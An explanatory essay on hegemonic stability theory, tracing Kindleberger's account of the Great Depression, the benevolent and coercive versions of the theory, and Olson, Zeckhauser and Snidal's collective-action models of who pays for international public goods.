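# Hegemonic stability theory: when a leading power provides public goods and when it extracts rents

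## What is a hegemon, and what is it supposed to supply?

In international relations, hegemonic stability theory holds that the world economy is most likely to stay open and stable when one state is much stronger than all the others. "Open" means that goods and money cross borders with few barriers, and "stable" means that trade and payments keep going even in bad years. Scholars call the strong state the hegemon and its position hegemony, after the Greek word for political leadership. The theory took shape in the 1970s, when several American scholars looked back at the Great Depression of the 1930s and wondered what would follow if the United States lost its lead.

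The vocabulary has since entered politics. In *Davos 2026* (2026), Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told the World Economic Forum that American hegemony had "helped provide public goods", including open sea lanes, a stable financial system and collective security. The economic historian Robert Skidelsky (2026) restated the point more strongly in *On Mark Carney and the Fate of Liberal Economies*, writing that American leadership provided these goods and that the rules-based order depended on it. Skidelsky's wording is closer to the theory, since Carney's "helped" leaves room for other contributors. In the same speech, Carney accused the great powers of using tariffs, finance and supply chains as weapons. The same state can provide public goods and use economic ties as weapons, and it is hard to say under which conditions it does each.

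### What makes a state a hegemon

A hegemon is a state so much stronger than the others that it can shape the rules of the international economy or security order. Scholars have never agreed on how much stronger it must be. In *State Power and the Structure of International Trade* (1976), the political scientist Stephen Krasner described a single state "much larger and relatively more advanced than its trading partners". Robert Keohane, another political scientist, required control over raw materials, capital and markets, and an advantage in making highly valued goods. Robert Gilpin quotes that list in *The Political Economy of International Relations* (1987) and adds that Britain and the United States exerted their influence largely through economic power, though each was the dominant military power of its day. Krasner thought force was an inefficient way to change another country's economic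 policy.

A hegemon also differs from an empire because the other states keep their own governments and can refuse its terms, though refusing may hurt them badly.

### Public goods, excludable goods and rents

A public good is one whose supplier cannot keep anyone from enjoying it, and one person's use of it leaves no less for others. A sea lane free of pirates is the usual international example, because once a navy has driven the pirates off, merchant ships of every country sail more safely. A business historian's blog post, Past Speaks' *Thinking Historically About Mark Carney’s Davos Comments About Global Public Goods* (2026), traces this service from the Royal Navy in the nineteenth century to the coalitions that the US Navy led against Somali pirates in the Gulf of Aden.

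With an excludable good, the supplier can shut out those who do not pay or obey. Military alliances work this way. In *Climate Clubs to Overcome Free-Riding*, an essay for Issues in Science and Technology, the economist William Nordhaus describes NATO as a club whose members owe defence spending and cooperation and get security in return. So "collective security", which Carney counted among the public goods, is at least partly something a hegemon can grant to some states and refuse to others. Gilpin called international security a debatable case.

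Even a sea lane can stop being a public good. A state that commands a narrow passage can stop ships, and so it can sell safe passage, which is much harder to do on the open ocean. In June 2026 Iran announced that it would seek service fees from ships crossing the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Persian Gulf, in exchange for ensuring their security, according to Egypt Independent's *Iran says it's looking to impose service fees, not tolls* (2026). President Donald Trump has said that the United States would put a 20% charge on cargo shipped through the same strait, and The Jerusalem Post's *Is it legal for Donald Trump to impose fees* discusses whether that would be legal. Whether a good is public therefore depends on geography, technology and the choices of the state in control.

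Free riding means benefiting from a good while leaving others to provide it. The United States did this for much of the nineteenth century. Britain kept its market open to American exporters, while the United States protected its own market with tariffs. Krasner records that it raised them during the Civil War and made no major cuts before 1914.

A rent is income from a protected or dominant position that exceeds the amount needed to get the good supplied. One example is seigniorage, the profit a state makes by issuing money. Foreigners must give up goods or assets to get the hegemon's currency, which costs very little to create. Gilpin writes that Britain, and to a much greater extent the United States, used seigniorage to their own advantage. Part of the profit may be fair payment for keeping the currency sound, and anything above that is rent.

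Under this definition, telling a price from a rent requires knowing what the hegemon would have done unpaid, which is seldom on record. Suppose a naval power spends $100 million a year patrolling a strait and collects $500 million in fees. If it would not have patrolled for less than $100 million, the rent is $400 million. But if its own trade through the strait is so valuable that it would have patrolled anyway, all $500 million is rent, though users might still think it fair to pay a share.

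What is a hegemon supposed to supply, apart from safe seas? Webb and Krasner (1989), in *Hegemonic stability theory*, give a list:

- It leads in lowering trade barriers and keeps its own market open during recessions.
- It manages the international monetary system: it issues the currency that others use, lends when cash runs short, above all in a crisis, and looks after the pattern of exchange rates.
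- It supplies investment capital to poorer regions and otherwise encourages their development.

An open market in a slump gives foreign producers somewhere to sell goods they cannot sell elsewhere. A loan in a panic lets a bank or government that is short of cash pay its debts before its creditors fail too. Strictly speaking, neither is a public good, because an importing country chooses whose goods to let in and a lender chooses its borrowers. But the effects reach everyone, since a panic that stops in one country does not spread to the next. Much of the literature calls both the help and its effects "public goods" without making this distinction.

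Whether these goods are purely public matters because a hegemon cannot withhold a pure public good from particular states, but it can withhold most of the items on Webb and Krasner's list. Gilpin points out that a hegemon can open its market to friendly states and close it to unfriendly ones, and that the economic ties that help it manage the world economy also let it exploit its position.

### Why nobody can tax the world

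Within a country, the government usually prevents free riding by taxing everyone to pay for public goods such as the coastguard. There is no government above states to do the same. Nordhaus (2015) traces this problem to principles that he dates to the 1648 Treaty of Westphalia. States are sovereign and legally equal, and each runs its internal affairs without interference from the others. A treaty therefore binds only the states that consent to it, and no majority of countries, however large, can legally make the others contribute.

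The Kyoto Protocol, an agreement to limit greenhouse gas emissions, ran into this problem. According to Nordhaus's essay on climate clubs, its original design would have covered 63% of the world's 1990 emissions. The United States withdrew in 2001, no middle-income or developing country joined in its place, and emissions grew fastest outside the agreement. By 2012 the protocol covered barely a fifth of world emissions. Gilpin describes the same problem in economic policy, where no world government can support demand in a slump or compensate the countries that lose from trade.

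A dominant state might provide public goods for two reasons. Its economy is so large that it receives much of the benefit of safe seas and stable markets, so it may find the expense worthwhile even if no other state contributes. It can also induce other states to cooperate by offering or denying access to its market and credit. It can partly substitute for the missing world government by writing rules, discouraging cheating and pressing others to share the cost.

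A hegemon is a poor substitute for a government in some respects. Taxpayers in a democracy can vote a government out, but other states can restrain a hegemon only to the extent that they can refuse or resist it. Gilpin thought that these states go along partly because they respect the hegemon's standing, and that the arrangement weakens when they come to see its conduct as self-serving or when its own citizens conclude that other countries are cheating. He also thought that a hegemon's strength is not enough to sustain a liberal world economy. The hegemon must be committed to open markets, and other major powers must have an interest in them. He argued that a dominant state without that commitment is more likely to build an imperial system, and his example, in 1987, was the Soviet bloc.

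Countries have supplied some global public goods with no hegemon in charge. The Past Speaks post mentions smallpox eradication, which many countries achieved through the World Health Organization while the United States and the Soviet Union were rivals.

### Who built the theory, and its two versions

In *A Really Big Question* (2008), the political economist Benjamin Cohen, who took part in the early debates, credits the theory to three scholars. They wrote within a few years of the collapse of the Bretton Woods system, the postwar monetary order in which the United States exchanged dollars for gold until 1971.

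Charles Kindleberger, an economist who had worked on the Marshall Plan, made the argument first. In *The World in Depression* (1973), he blamed the severity of the 1930s slump on the absence of a country both able and willing to steady the world economy. He preferred the terms "leadership" and "responsibility" to "hegemony". In *U.S. Power and the Multinational Corporation* (1975), Gilpin agreed that a liberal economy needs a manager but put the hegemon's own interest at the centre. He extended this into a general account of history in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), arguing that the strongest states build an order that suits them, and rising states try to rewrite it as long as they expect to gain more than they lose by trying. Krasner's 1976 article dealt only with trade. Keohane named the theory in 1980 but did not accept it, and in *After Hegemony* (1984) he argued that states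 can go on cooperating after a hegemon has declined.

Webb and Krasner sort this work into two versions, which differ over what stands in the way of an open economy.

In Kindleberger's collective goods version of the theory, every country would gain from openness and stability, but countries have trouble organising to provide them. A small or medium-sized country knows that its own contribution will hardly affect whether the world economy stays stable, so it is tempted to look after itself and leave the work to others. If all countries were this size, too little of the work would get done. A hegemon is large enough for its own effort to determine whether the world economy stays stable.

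The security version, which Gilpin and Krasner added, drops the assumption of a common interest and considers relative gains, which the collective goods version leaves out. Suppose open trade raises one country's income by 2% and its rival's by 6%. Both are richer, but the rival can now afford more weapons. If the first country is powerful and fears the second, it may restrict trade and accept the lost income.

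Krasner argues that a hegemon concerned with power would still want openness, because it would lose less than its smaller partners if trade stopped. If trade makes up a tenth of a large country's economy and half of a small neighbour's, a break between them would inconvenience the large country and could ruin the small one, so the threat of a break gives leverage mainly to the large country. A large and advanced state would also lose less because it can move workers and capital into new industries more easily. Openness raises its income, disturbs its society relatively little and adds to its leverage. Small countries accept openness because they gain so much income from trade, and because their political power would be slight in any case. Krasner found medium-sized countries hard to predict, since much depends on how the hegemon uses its resources.

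He attached two qualifications that later summaries often omit. Openness helps the hegemon's growth only while it keeps its technological lead, since its competitors also learn from trade and investment. And a world of many small, highly developed states would probably be open even without a hegemon.

Most of the later debate followed the collective goods version, as Webb and Krasner complained. This made it harder to see how a hegemon might extract rents as well as provide public goods. If the only problem is who will pay for the goods, the worst a hegemon can do is stop paying. But Krasner's reasoning implies that an open economy gives the hegemon a way to pressure other states while it is still supplying what they need.

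Writers distinguish a benevolent hegemon from a coercive one. A benevolent hegemon bears most of the cost of public goods while others share the benefit. A coercive hegemon makes others help pay for the international order, though they may still gain on balance. An exploitative or predatory hegemon uses its power to take from others, including its allies, whether or not it supplies anything in return.

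### The two hegemonies and the gap between them

Gilpin counts only two hegemonies that produced a liberal world economy. He excludes the seventeenth-century Dutch, who had the leading economy but lacked comparable influence over other states. The trade dates below come from Krasner, and the monetary history follows the conventional account that Eichengreen summarises and tests in *Hegemonic Stability Theories of the International Monetary System*.

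| Years | Leading power | Trade | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1815–1914 (Pax Britannica) | Britain | European tariffs fall from the 1820s; Britain ends agricultural protection in 1846 and signs a free-trade treaty with France in 1860; most of the continent turns back to protection from the late 1870s | Gold standard in the later part of the period |
| 1919–1939 | None | Tariffs rise in the 1920s, then sharply after the US Smoot-Hawley Act of 1930; Britain abandons free trade in 1932 | Unstable gold-exchange standard |
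| From 1945 | United States | Repeated rounds of multilateral tariff cuts, beginning at Geneva in 1947 | Bretton Woods system until 1971 |

Two periods of hegemony and the gap between them are thin evidence for a general theory, and they fit it only loosely. European tariffs began to rise again while Britain was still the leading power. Cohen notes that Krasner's argument accounted for only three of the six periods Krasner examined, from 1820 to the 1970s.

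The end of the American period has caused the most trouble. Krasner dated serious decline from as early as 1960, Kindleberger from some point between 1963 and 1971, and Gilpin from after the mid-1960s. All three expected the world economy to become less open and less stable. Webb and Krasner found in 1989 that trade was still growing faster than output, but this did not clearly refute the prediction, because they also found that the American decline had stopped. The United States' share of the output of the OECD, the organisation of the richer market economies, fell from 57.7% in 1953 to 40.4% in 1970, but was still 39.8% in 1986.

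## Why did Kindleberger trace the Great Depression to a missing leader?

Kindleberger's *The World in Depression* began as a volume in an economic history of Europe. Most earlier accounts of the Depression, often by Americans, had focused on causes in the United States. Kindleberger also followed the slump through Vienna, Berlin and London, and concluded that a recession became a catastrophe because no country took charge of stopping it.

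Eichengreen and DeLong, in *New preface to Charles Kindleberger, The World in Depression 1929-1939*, draw three lessons from the book, about panic, contagion and hegemony. The first is that financial markets are prone to panic. Kindleberger borrowed from the economist Hyman Minsky the idea that a boom feeds on itself until it breaks, and then everyone tries to sell at once. He also argued that markets can stay wrong for a very long time, in reply to Milton Friedman's claim that speculators who push prices away from their proper level lose money and drop out.

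Panic also crosses borders, because banks in one country keep deposits in another and investors who see one large bank fail begin to suspect the rest. A government can calm a panic among its own country's banks, but no government is responsible for calming one that spreads across countries. Kindleberger thought Britain had done this before 1914 and the United States did it after 1945.

Kindleberger's work on the Marshall Plan probably inclined him to this view. Early in 1947, he and two other young economists at the State Department drafted the proposal that became the plan's basis. Cohen, in *A Really Big Question*, calls hegemonic stability theory "simply the Marshall Plan writ large".

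### What a stabiliser does in a slump

In 1973 Kindleberger gave the stabiliser three tasks: to keep a fairly open market for distress goods, to make long-term loans abroad during downturns, and to discount in a crisis. By the revised edition of 1986 he had added two more, keeping exchange rates reasonably stable and getting governments to coordinate their economic policies.

Distress goods are products that exporters cannot sell at a normal price and must sell for whatever they can get. If a large market stays open to these goods, exporters earn some income and can keep servicing their debts and buying imports. If it closes, the goods go to the remaining markets, where they push prices down further and give those countries a reason to raise tariffs too.

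Long-term lending can fill the same gap in a country's foreign earnings. Suppose a coffee exporter earns $100 million a year abroad, owes $30 million in debt payments and spends $90 million on imports, borrowing the missing $20 million. If the price of coffee falls by a quarter and the lending stops, the country earns $75 million and has $45 million left after paying its creditors, so it must halve its imports or default. Halving imports reduces other countries' exports, and defaulting damages their banks. A new loan or a better market for coffee would prevent both, but private lenders are least willing to lend at such times.

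Discounting a bill means paying cash for it before it falls due, at slightly less than its face value. In a panic, a lender with plenty of cash can lend to a sound bank against its loans, and depositors who know it will do so have less reason to run. Kindleberger (1988), in *The 1930s and the 1980s*, stresses speed because such a lender may have to act within hours. He also admits that bankers take more risks when they expect a rescue.

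The two later tasks concern policies that help one country at the expense of others. A country that devalues makes its exports cheaper, and its competitors may respond with their own devaluations or tariffs. Interest rates raise a similar problem when exchange rates are fixed. Eichengreen (2002) explains in *Still Fettered After All These Years* that a country that cuts its rate alone loses money to countries with higher rates, which endangers its currency. If several countries cut rates together, their currencies need not weaken against one another.

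All five tasks can burden the leader. For example, its farmers face cheap imports in a bad year, and some of its foreign loans go unpaid. Kindleberger wrote in 1973 that the leading country must take on "an undue share of the burdens of the system". He said more about why the system needed a leader than about why any state would agree to those terms, which is a collective action problem.

### From the end of American lending to the fall of sterling

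Foreign lending faltered before the crash. From 1928 the boom on Wall Street pushed up interest rates and drew money away from foreign bonds, which countries such as Germany, Australia and Argentina had come to depend on. By Kindleberger's figures, new foreign issues in the United States fell to $80 million in the third quarter of 1929, then recovered to $430 million in the second quarter of 1930. He thought this recovery feverish, because borrowers had put off many of these loans while rates were high.

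Commodity prices had meanwhile collapsed. Exporters shipped many goods unsold to New York, where brokers bought them on bank credit. After the crash the banks, busy untangling their loans to stockbrokers, cut off this credit. Coffee, cocoa, copper, hides, rubber, silk, tin and zinc fell by 10 to 25%. Goods that banks financed elsewhere, such as sugar from American-owned plantations, fell much less, which is Kindleberger's best evidence that the shortage of credit mattered.

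In June 1930 President Herbert Hoover signed the Smoot-Hawley tariff over the protests of 1,028 economists, and more than forty countries retaliated. Kindleberger called the result a disaster but thought it far-fetched to blame the tariff for the crash or for the deflation that followed. In the standard Keynesian model, a tariff raises spending at home, and the effect turns negative only when other countries retaliate. The tariff mattered to his argument mainly because the largest creditor country was closing its market when its debtors most needed to sell there.

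The best-known chart in *The World in Depression* is a spiral showing the monthly imports of 75 countries, drawn from League of Nations figures. Imports fell by two thirds, from $2,998 million in January 1929 to $992 million in January 1933. Much of the fall was in prices, so the volume of trade shrank by less, but the lost revenue still mattered to debtors with fixed payments to make.

The panic of 1931 started in Vienna, a minor financial centre, when the Creditanstalt, Austria's largest bank, revealed heavy losses in May. The Bank for International Settlements, which central banks had founded the year before, put together a loan of about $14 million that ran out within days. German banks held deposits in Vienna, and the run spread to Berlin. London's merchant banks had lent to German banks and firms, and could not get their money back when Germany froze payments in July. Investors began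 to sell sterling. Britain left the gold standard on 21 September, and investors then began to sell dollars. Although the United States held more gold than any other country, the Federal Reserve, its central bank, defended the dollar by raising its New York discount rate from 1.5% to 3.5% in October. This made credit more expensive while American banks were failing.

### "Couldn't" and "wouldn't"

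Kindleberger summed up the position in 1929 in a sentence that Eichengreen and DeLong quote: "the British couldn't and the United States wouldn't."

The evidence that Britain was unable to lead is fairly strong. Unemployment was in double digits before the slump began, and the pound was overvalued after Winston Churchill restored it to its prewar gold value in 1925. In 1931 the Bank of England said it was too weak to lend more to central Europe. But Kindleberger also described a choice. In a passage quoted by Kirkus Reviews in 1973, he wrote that by the early 1930s Britain had turned away from a world role in favour of the Commonwealth and the freedom to manage its own currency.

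American unwillingness to lead had several causes. The Allies still owed the United States money from the First World War, and interest on such debts made up almost 6% of the Treasury's receipts in fiscal 1931, according to Morrison's *The London Monetary and Economic Conference of 1933*. The American public was assumed to regard the debts as ordinary contracts. Franklin Roosevelt's administration then avoided foreign agreements that might endanger the New Deal, its domestic recovery programme. Before and during the London conference of 1933, Poland, Belgium, Japan and Britain put forward plans for recovery. Kindleberger recalls that these were ignored as long as they amounted to suggestions from others that the United States spend its money.

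Still, "wouldn't" is too strong. Hoover suspended war-debt payments for a year in June 1931, and that summer lenders in New York and Paris advanced Britain about £130 million to defend the pound, but it fell anyway. Kindleberger has to argue that this help was too late and too small, which is harder to prove than a refusal.

It is also uncertain how much the United States could have done. According to Eichengreen, it then accounted for less than a quarter of world output and 15% of world exports. The formula leaves out France, which had been drawing in gold since the later 1920s. In his 1988 lecture, Kindleberger said that France, like the United States, had not awakened to its international responsibilities. With two reluctant creditors, the failure looks more like a quarrel among several countries, any of which could have helped, than the lack of a leader.

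If Kindleberger was even roughly right that the United States was unwilling to lead, a large economy is not enough to make a country a stabiliser. The United States had the world's largest economy in 1929 and did not stabilise the world economy. Kindleberger thought this changed after 1945 because Americans had learned from the Depression, but he did not think the lesson would necessarily last. In 1973 he expected American willingness to bear the cost to falter.

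### Leadership and the word "hegemony"

In the 1970s political scientists turned the argument into a theory about power, and Kindleberger objected to this in the 1980s. In his 1981 article "Dominance and Leadership in the International Economy", he borrowed the French economist François Perroux's definition of dominance, in which one country dominates another when the second must take account of what the first does, while the first can ignore the second. Leadership, for Kindleberger, meant persuading others to follow a course that might not suit their short-run interest. He granted that this involves some arm-twisting and some bribery. But he thought that too little power at the centre, with too many countries free riding, was a greater danger to the world than domination.

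Perroux defined dominance as a relationship, so a country can be dominant whether it behaves well or badly, whereas leadership is a matter of conduct. A state may therefore be both dominant and a leader, but we cannot tell from Kindleberger's distinction when a dominant state will choose to lead.

Kindleberger's 1985 presidential address to the American Economic Association, published as *International Public Good without International Government* (Kindleberger 1986), described the problem in terms of public goods. He doubted that habit would sustain cooperation for long once the leading country's commitment weakened. *Leadership*, a chapter on these years by Mehrling (2022), connects the address with the Plaza Accord, in which five rich countries agreed that year to bring down the dollar. Kindleberger had high hopes for American leadership after the accord, but they were not fulfilled.

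Kindleberger disliked the word "hegemony" because it suggested force. Reich and Lebow (2017), in *Influence and Hegemony*, write that he "railed against the term", and they cite his 1986 review of Keohane's *After Hegemony*. In the 1990s, when he was in his eighties, he and his old friend F. Taylor Ostrander wrote an essay about the West German currency reform of 1948, in which both had taken part. The essay was partly an attempt to reclaim his idea from the scholars who had developed it. The reform may have done the Germans a great deal of good, but it was an awkward example for someone who disliked the overtones of force, because the Western Allies imposed it on a country they were occupying.

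Kindleberger thought the stabiliser could also be something other than a state. At the end of his 1973 book he named three good outcomes: renewed American leadership, European leadership, or international institutions with real authority. He found the third the most attractive and perhaps the least likely. By 1988 he was complaining that the International Monetary Fund made decisions too slowly to be much use in a panic.

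### If the Federal Reserve was to blame

Friedman and Anna Schwartz had offered a simpler explanation in *A Monetary History of the United States* (1963). As Eichengreen summarises it, the Federal Reserve raised interest rates in 1928 and 1929 to curb speculation in shares, though little else in the economy justified the increases. Benjamin Strong, who had led the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, died in 1928. The board in Washington was inexperienced and at odds with the regional banks, and it did not loosen policy enough as output fell.

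Kindleberger thought this account relied too much on one cause and one country. He pointed out that the New York bank had cut its discount rate from 6% before the crash to 2.5% by June 1930 without reviving confidence. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because money can be very tight even when the discount rate is low. If prices fall by 10% over a year, someone who borrows at 2.5% repays in dollars that buy a ninth more, so the real cost of the loan is nearly 14%.

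Eichengreen's objections are better. The rise in American interest rates was no larger than many the Federal Reserve has made since, yet world industrial production fell by 10% between 1929 and 1930. The economies of Germany, Canada, Argentina and Australia went into decline before the American economy did. Falling American demand for their goods cannot explain that, because American imports did not peak until the first half of 1929.

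Even if Friedman and Schwartz were right about the United States, it could still have led, mainly by managing its own economy competently and only secondarily by being generous, though this would hardly have looked like leadership. A Federal Reserve that kept American banks open and the money supply steady would have kept Americans buying foreign goods. Other countries would have gained without the United States bearing any "undue share". Bernanke and James give this some support in *The Gold Standard, Deflation, and Financial Crisis in the Great Depression*, where they find that banking panics, particularly the American ones, may have made deflation worse throughout the world.

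### If the gold standard was to blame

Under the gold standard, governments promised to exchange their currencies for gold at a fixed rate. In *Golden Fetters*, Eichengreen argues that this promise spread the slump and prevented governments from fighting it. When American interest rates rose in 1928, money flowed to New York, and other central banks had to raise their own rates or lose gold. Investors doubted that some of them could keep the promise, so those banks had to raise rates by more than the Federal Reserve had. This explains why countries that relied on foreign loans went into the slump first.

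The same promise shrank the money supply in 1931. Central banks held part of their reserves in gold and part in foreign currencies, chiefly sterling and dollars. After Britain devalued, holding foreign currencies looked risky, so central banks exchanged them for gold. The world's stock of gold had not grown, so total reserves fell, and so did the money they backed. Eichengreen calculates that countries other than Britain and the United States held reserves worth 1.60 times their gold at the end of 1929 and 1.23 times at the end of 1931. Other things equal, that implies a 23% fall in their money supplies. In the United States, bank failures reduced the money supply more than this loss of reserves did.

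Countries began to recover after they left gold, which let their central banks cut interest rates and lend freely to banks in trouble. This is a problem for Kindleberger's argument, because a leader that lent heavily to keep Austria, Germany and Britain on gold might have prolonged the system that was doing the harm. A leader in 1931 would very likely have tried. Eichengreen and Peter Temin find in *The Gold Standard and the Great Depression* that nearly everyone who made policy between the wars believed strongly in gold, until mass politics defeated that belief. A United States more willing to lead, but with the same officials, could have pressed other countries to balance their budgets and defend their currencies.

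In 1927 the Federal Reserve did try to help. Strong met the leading European central bankers on Long Island, and the Fed then lowered its interest rate, partly so that the Bank of England would not have to raise its own. Critics say the lower rate inflated the Wall Street bubble. Eichengreen thinks they exaggerate the foreign motive, since American industry and farming were also weak that year, but he agrees that the boom began to get out of control around then.

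In his account, a leader could have helped in two ways. It could have expanded the money supply at home, which the United States could arguably have done without waiting for others, and it could have organised emergency loans and joint cuts in interest rates. Eichengreen disagrees with Kindleberger on the second point. He holds that the prewar gold standard had survived its crises because several central banks helped one another, on a scale beyond any one country's means. His *Hegemonic Stability Theories of the International Monetary System* had already found much of the monetary record hard to reconcile with a single manager. Kindleberger in effect replied that somebody has to start the cooperation. He admired the swap network of 1961, through which central banks lend one another currency at short notice, but observed that the banks with strong currencies must take the lead in activating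 it and that any of them can undermine it by holding back.

The Austrian rescue of 1931 can support either man's argument. The Bank of France hesitated to help, and for a time disputes over reparations, German battleships and a proposed Austro-German customs union kept the Bank for International Settlements from lending. A single lender with enough gold would not have needed French consent. It could also have set its own political terms, as the French government did when it tried to make Austria give up the customs union in return for a loan.

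## When does one large state pay for what everyone enjoys?

Kindleberger left open why any state would accept an "undue share" of the burden. The economist Mancur Olson had already offered a reason in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). A member of a group will pay for a public good alone if its own benefit exceeds the whole cost, even without generosity or a sense of responsibility.

### One payer or several

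Suppose clearing a sea lane of pirates costs 30 and a clear lane is worth 100 to the world. A state that receives 40% of the benefit nets 10 even if it pays the entire bill. Olson called a group with such a member a privileged group. The other states share the remaining 60 and pay nothing. A state that receives 15% of the benefit therefore nets 15, more than the hegemon.

Now suppose that five states receive 20% each. Any of them would lose 10 by paying alone, but two that split the bill would net 5 each. Political scientists use the term k-group for the smallest set of states that would gain by supplying the good even if nobody else contributed. Here k, the size of that group, is two. With ten equal states it would be four, and with fifty it would be sixteen. Sixteen governments are harder to bring together than two, which is one reason to expect large groups to fail.

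A k-group can pay but might not. Each of the five states would rather be among the three that pay nothing and gain 20 than among the two that pay and net 5. If they all wait for others to pay, the pirates stay. A hegemon with 40% of the benefit has no reason to wait, because it knows that nobody else will pay. The others know that it has no reason to wait, so they can safely let it pay.

In this example the hegemon pays because its benefit of 40 exceeds the cost of 30, regardless of its rank among states. If the other states' trade grew until a clear lane was worth 160 to the world, the hegemon's share would fall from 40% to 25%, but it would still gain 40 and still pay. So a hegemon may be as willing to pay as before when its share of world output falls because other countries have grown, unless their growth also makes the good more expensive to supply.

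### Why small allies pay less

Most public goods can be supplied in varying amounts. A navy can patrol more or less often, and an alliance can have a larger or smaller army. In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) asked how much each member of an alliance would supply if it considered only its own interest. They imagined two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, which face the same costs but value defence differently.

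As an illustration, suppose the two countries supply a total of G units of defence, and each country's payoff is a·ln G minus its own contribution, where a measures its stake in the good. The natural logarithm, ln, makes each extra unit of defence worth less than the one before. An extra unit is worth a/G to a country and costs 1, so a country on its own buys defence until G equals a. If Big Atlantis has a stake of 10 and Little Atlantis a stake of 8, Big Atlantis would buy 10 units alone and Little Atlantis would buy 8 alone.

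If they form an alliance and keep these armies, they have 18 units between them, and the last unit is worth less to either of them than it costs. Both cut back, and Big Atlantis stops when the total is 10. Another unit is then worth only 0.8 to Little Atlantis, less than it costs, so Little Atlantis ends up buying no units, although its stake is four fifths as large as its ally's. It also has more protection than it bought when it was alone.

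The alliance as a whole has too little defence. When G is 10, one more unit costs 1 but is worth 1 to Big Atlantis and 0.8 to Little Atlantis, or 1.8 in all. Their combined payoff would be highest at 18 units. Big Atlantis stops at 10 because it ignores what its defence is worth to its ally. So a hegemon that pays the whole cost may still supply much less than would be best for all the states that benefit.

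In practice, allies seldom cut their defence spending to zero. Free protection leaves a small country with more money, some of which it will usually spend on defence. In an all-out war it may spend all of that money on defence, in which case it does not cut its own effort when an ally does more. Olson and Zeckhauser point out that Britain's war effort did not slacken between 1941 and 1944, even as the United States contributed more and more to the Allied side.

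They tested the argument on fourteen NATO members in 1964. The United States spent 9.0% of its national product on defence, Britain 7.0%, West Germany 5.5%, Belgium 3.7%, Denmark 3.3% and Luxembourg 1.7%. The correlation between the members' ranking by size of economy and their ranking by share spent on defence was 0.49, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. It was statistically significant, and average income per person did not explain it. By the same figures, the United States had about 60% of the members' combined product and accounted for about 71% of their defence spending.

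This supports the theory, but in a sample of only fourteen countries, one can change the result a great deal. Without the United States the correlation is only about 0.36, which could easily be chance. Without Portugal it is about 0.73. Portugal was one of the poorest members but spent 7.7% of its national product on defence, partly because it was fighting an independence movement in Angola. Olson and Zeckhauser explained such cases by arguing that an army also serves purposes unrelated to the alliance, and a country will pay for those itself. They drew the odd conclusion that allies who distrust one another may contribute more than allies who get on well.

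They found similar patterns elsewhere. Among 97 members of the United Nations in 1961, those with larger economies paid more relative to their assessed contributions. Larger donors also tended to give a larger share of their income in foreign aid, though the relation fell just short of statistical significance in one of the two years they examined.

Later studies of NATO and the Warsaw Pact mostly find that larger allies bear heavier defence burdens. But Oneal and Whatley (1996), in *The effect of alliance membership on national defense burdens, 1953--88*, noted that researchers had rarely checked whether the same pattern holds among states without allies. If large states outside alliances also spend more of their income on defence, perhaps because they have wider ambitions, the NATO pattern is much weaker evidence of free riding.

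### Sharing the cost of each extra unit

NATO's common pipelines and supply depots provide a better test, because the members had agreed in advance what percentage of the bill each would pay. If Little Atlantis pays 8/18 of the cost of every unit and Big Atlantis pays 10/18, both gain from each extra unit until the total reaches 18. Both therefore want 18 units, which is also the best amount for the two together.

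For these facilities, the usual pattern was reversed, as the theory predicts. The United States had about 63% of the members' combined income in 1960 and paid 37% of the costs. Norway had about half of one percent of the income and paid more than 2%. Olson and Zeckhauser thought the agreed percentages were the main reason, but they admitted there were others. The facilities were all in continental Europe, became the property of the host countries and brought them foreign currency. The programme was also cheap enough for a small country to buy some prestige by paying a little extra.

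Small allies can lose if agreed percentages are also used to fund armies. In the illustration, Little Atlantis has a payoff of 18.4 when its ally supplies 10 units for nothing, but only 15.1 when it pays 8 towards a total of 18. Big Atlantis gains more than Little Atlantis loses, so it could offer compensation, but without compensation Little Atlantis should refuse.

Buchholz, Cornes and Peters (2004), in *Lindahl vs. Cournot Nash*, found that everyone is likely to gain from cost shares that match benefits if incomes are not too unequal or if there are many countries. In their example of two countries with the same tastes, both gain only if each has between four ninths and five ninths of their combined income. Outside that range, the poorer country is better off if the richer one keeps paying too much. A very unequal group may therefore find it hard to agree on a cost-sharing formula, even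 though it would increase the total benefit.

Olson and Zeckhauser thought a large state could put little pressure on its allies to pay by threatening to leave them undefended. If an ally falls, the enemy grows stronger, which hurts the large state too. The large state also has little to gain, because even a generous contribution from a small country adds little to the total. Their argument assumes that the large state cares a great deal about keeping its allies out of enemy hands. If it cares less, the threat is more believable, and it can charge for protection.

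They also thought that it was pointless to lecture small allies about fairness, because small and large members alike were following their own interests.

### Snidal's objection: the others may act together

By the 1980s many scholars assumed that a hegemon's decline would leave public goods without a supplier. Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, objected that this follows only if the issue at stake is a public good and states cannot act collectively.

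Snidal first separated the benevolent and coercive strands of the theory because they differ on who gains. A hegemon that can in effect tax other states may keep much of the gain for itself. Snidal thought much of the theory's appeal came from its picture of how the benefits are distributed. But both strands depend on the same two assumptions.

The assumption that the goods are public limits how widely the theory applies, because open markets and many of the other goods at issue are partly excludable. Hausken and Plümper (1996), in *Hegemons, Leaders and Followers*, agree that exclusion is possible in nearly everything except monetary affairs, but say it is costly. A government has to identify rule-breakers and act against them. Without this enforcement, an open market is close to a public good. Enforcement can itself be a public good, because the state that punishes a cheat bears the cost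 while every other state benefits.

The assumption about collective action is more important, because if it fails the theory may be wrong even about pure public goods. In the pirate example, suppose the hegemon's share of the benefit falls from 40% to 28% and three other states have 24% each. None of the four will pay 30 alone, so on the usual reasoning the patrols end. But any two of them would gain by sharing the cost. If the old hegemon and one partner pay 15 each, the patrols continue and the hegemon nets 13, compared with 10 when it was stronger and paid for everything.

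The leading state's decline can also increase the supply of a good that can be provided in varying amounts. The table uses the same payoff formula as before, with stakes that add up to 20 in every case. It illustrates Snidal's conclusion but is not one of his models.

| Stakes | Who supplies the good | Total supply | Combined payoff of all states |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state with 10, many small states with 10 between them | The hegemon alone | 10 | 36.1 |
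| Four states with 5 each | Each looks after itself | 5 | 27.2 |
| Four states with 5 each | Three states act jointly | 15 | 39.2 |

A hegemon with half the world's stake in a public good takes account of only that half when it decides how much to supply. If four states with equal stakes take its place, any three acting jointly take account of three quarters, so they supply more than the hegemon did. If the four fail to cooperate, the usual theory is right and supply falls by half.

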